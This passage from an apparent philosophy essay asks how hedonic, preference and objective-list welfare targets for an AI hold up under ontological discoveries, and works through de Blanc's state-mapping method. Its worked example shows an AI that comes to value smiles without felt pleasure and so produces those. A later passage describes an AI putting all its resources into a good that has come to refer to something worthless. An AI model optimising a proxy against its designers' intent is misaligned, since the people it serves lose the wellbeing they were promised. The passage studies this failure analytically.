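| Discovery | Hedonic target | Preference target | Objective-list target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phenomenal consciousness as usually conceived | Refers to nothing, or to too many things | Mostly intact, unless desires have to be felt | Loses pleasure and aesthetic experience; loses everything if Lee is right |
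| Experience in nearly all matter | Refers to far more than intended, with no way to check | Nearly intact | Pleasure and perhaps knowledge spread; friendship does not |
| Often no fact about preferences | Intact, unless pleasure is a kind of wanting | Several candidates with conflicting best outcomes | Friendship and achievement damaged; health intact |
| Persons copied, merged or divided | Mostly intact, but the number of subjects may be unclear | Wishes about oneself, and the weight of each wish, become unclear | Most goods need a separate ruling |
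| The world is a simulation | Intact where the people in it are conscious | Mostly intact, except for wishes about ultimate reality | Mostly intact, except for goods that need a real past |

The hedonic target has the two worst results in the table and some of the best, so which target looks worst overall depends on how likely each discovery is.

### A difference that no prediction reveals

The first two discoveries cause so much trouble for a hedonic target partly because feeling may make no difference to what an AI can predict. De Blanc's method lets us state this exactly. The derivation here applies his formula to a case he did not consider, and no published source supports it.

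Suppose the AI's old model contains two states, Alone and Enjoying. The AI can arrange a visit, which always leads to Enjoying, or do nothing, which always leads to Alone. Its camera shows a smile only in Enjoying. The designers wanted Ruth to feel pleasure, so they gave Enjoying utility 1 and Alone utility 0.

The new model splits Enjoying into two states, Felt and Unfelt. A visit leads to each with probability ½. Both show a smile, and whatever the AI does next has the same effect in both. De Blanc requires the map φ from new states to old ones to ignore the states' labels.

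1. Let φ send both Felt and Unfelt to Enjoying, and let φ⁻¹ send Enjoying to each of them with probability ½. Each model then reproduces the other's predictions exactly, so every term in de Blanc's total is zero. No total can be lower.
2. No other φ does as well. The sensor term is zero only if φ sends each new state to an old state with the same camera reading, and Enjoying is the only old state with a smile.
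3. The new utilities are therefore U(φ(Felt)) = U(φ(Unfelt)) = 1.

The AI can no longer distinguish a happy Ruth from a Ruth who smiles and feels nothing. If unfelt smiles are easier to produce, it will produce those.

Even if the designers had foreseen the problem and put the distinction in the old model, with utility 1 for Felt and 0 for Unfelt, it would not have helped. Suppose the new model contains the same two states, but calls Felt X and Unfelt Y. For any number *p* from 0 to 1, φ can treat X as Felt with probability *p* and as Unfelt with probability 1 − *p*, and treat Y the other way round. Every such map has a total of zero. The utility of X is then *p*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and at *p* = 0 the AI values Unfelt instead of Felt. Feeling is like the coin in the sealed box, except that here the AI's whole target depends on telling the two states apart.

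The argument fails if experience is a functional property. If feeling something consists in, say, the broadcast of information throughout the brain, a state cannot lose its feeling and keep all its effects. A detailed enough model would have different entries for Felt and Unfelt, and φ could use them. The model could also show the difference if only living tissue can feel, because sensors can distinguish neurons from silicon. The argument has full force only on views where feeling makes no difference to anything the AI could observe or bring about. In practice, it also has force whenever the AI's model is too coarse to show the difference.

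The same test is less of a problem for preferences. A model that contained only Ruth's choices would be the same for her and the anti-rational Ruth, but a brain scan counts as a sensor reading and might separate them. Dana's affection might also be detectable, because De Blanc's tables have an entry for every action the AI could take, including actions it will never take. If one of those actions is offering Dana the pill that makes her feel decent, a caring Dana and an uncaring Dana have different entries.

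Some listed goods do worse because they depend on the past. In a finite state model, what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. Suppose that in one state Ruth has climbed a mountain, and in another someone has planted the memory, the photographs and the scar on her knee so well that no future test could reveal it. The two states have the same future and the same sensor readings, so φ cannot distinguish them, although only one includes an achievement. The same problem affects the shared history of a friendship and Ruth's wish to have really climbed the mountain, but not her pleasure in remembering the climb.

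### The case against each target

One argument that a hedonic target fares worst is that it depends on a single referent. If that referent disappears or the AI mistakes it for something else, nothing else in the target limits the damage. Behaviour may not reveal the error either. The entry on ontological crises on LessWrong, an online forum, warns that a change of ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong, but if people smiled without feeling pleasure, nothing would appear to have gone wrong.

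The best reply is that this objection assumes the most pessimistic view of what feeling is. If experience is functional, the AI can look for it, and the uncertainty mostly concerns octopuses, electrons and software. A hedonic AI that restricted itself to humans and similar animals would avoid most of those cases, but it would also neglect any other minds that can suffer. It would have less trouble with simulations and divided persons than an AI pursuing preference satisfaction or objective goods, and it would not need to interpret anyone's wishes.

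One objection to a preference target is that it depends on concepts of all the different things people want, such as feeling happy, having true friends or going to heaven. A discovery that breaks any of these concepts breaks part of the target. Any discovery that would damage a hedonic or objective-list target therefore also damages a preference target, as long as somebody wants the thing in question. The AI also has to identify the preferences themselves, and there may often be no fact about what they are.

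One defence of preference satisfaction is that an ontological shift usually affects only some preferences. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy a grandson's wish for his dead grandfather to be at peace, but his wish for a glass of water is unaffected. A preference also belongs to someone who may be able to say what she wants in light of the discovery. An AI pursuing pleasure or objective goods has no comparable authority to consult. This defence is weakest for infants and animals, who can't answer, and for a discovery that undermines attitudes in general, because people's answers would then no longer report any preferences.

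An objective-list target has the most boundaries because each good has its own. A discovery may split the concept of one good, such as friendship, and leave another, such as knowledge, intact. *AI Wellbeing* presents it as a problem for objective-list theories that nothing unifies their open-ended list of goods. Without a unifying principle, an AI also has no rule for cases its designers did not foresee. People could write new rules as cases arise, but each ruling would again raise the question, posed in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, of who should decide what goes on the list.

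Johnston (1992) offers one reply in *Reasons and reductionism*. He accepts that many of our boundaries follow our practical concerns rather than the basic divisions of reality, but writes that when those concerns survive criticism, the boundaries are "as “deep” as anything ever gets". The concept of friendship would then not be defective just because no physicist could discover where friendship ends. This defends the boundaries people already have, but it helps less when an AI has to extend them to cases where people's concerns have not yet settled.

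Another reply is that a list of goods fails only in part. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the list has five goods and each independently has a one-in-five chance of losing its referent. The AI would then have about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of losing all five, whereas a hedonic target with the same odds would lose everything one time in five. But the list would have about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of losing at least one good.

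Whether a partial failure is harmless depends on how the good fails and how the AI combines the goods. If the AI adds them up, a good that no longer refers to anything contributes nothing, and the AI goes on promoting the other four. A good that comes to refer to something worthless but easy to produce is much more dangerous, because the AI will put all its resources into producing it. If the AI instead judges a life by whichever good that life has least of, a good with no referent is the greater danger, because it keeps every life at zero whatever the AI does. A good that refers to something worthless then does limited harm, because the AI still has to supply the other four.

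The example's assumption of independence is also doubtful, because most of the goods on published lists require minds. If there were a one-in-ten chance of discovering that nobody has the kind of mind these goods require, the chance of losing the whole list would be at least one in ten, over 300 times the earlier figure. Adding more goods of the same kind would not reduce this chance. Health is the most likely exception, but if Lee is right, even a healthy liver does not benefit its owner unless she is conscious.
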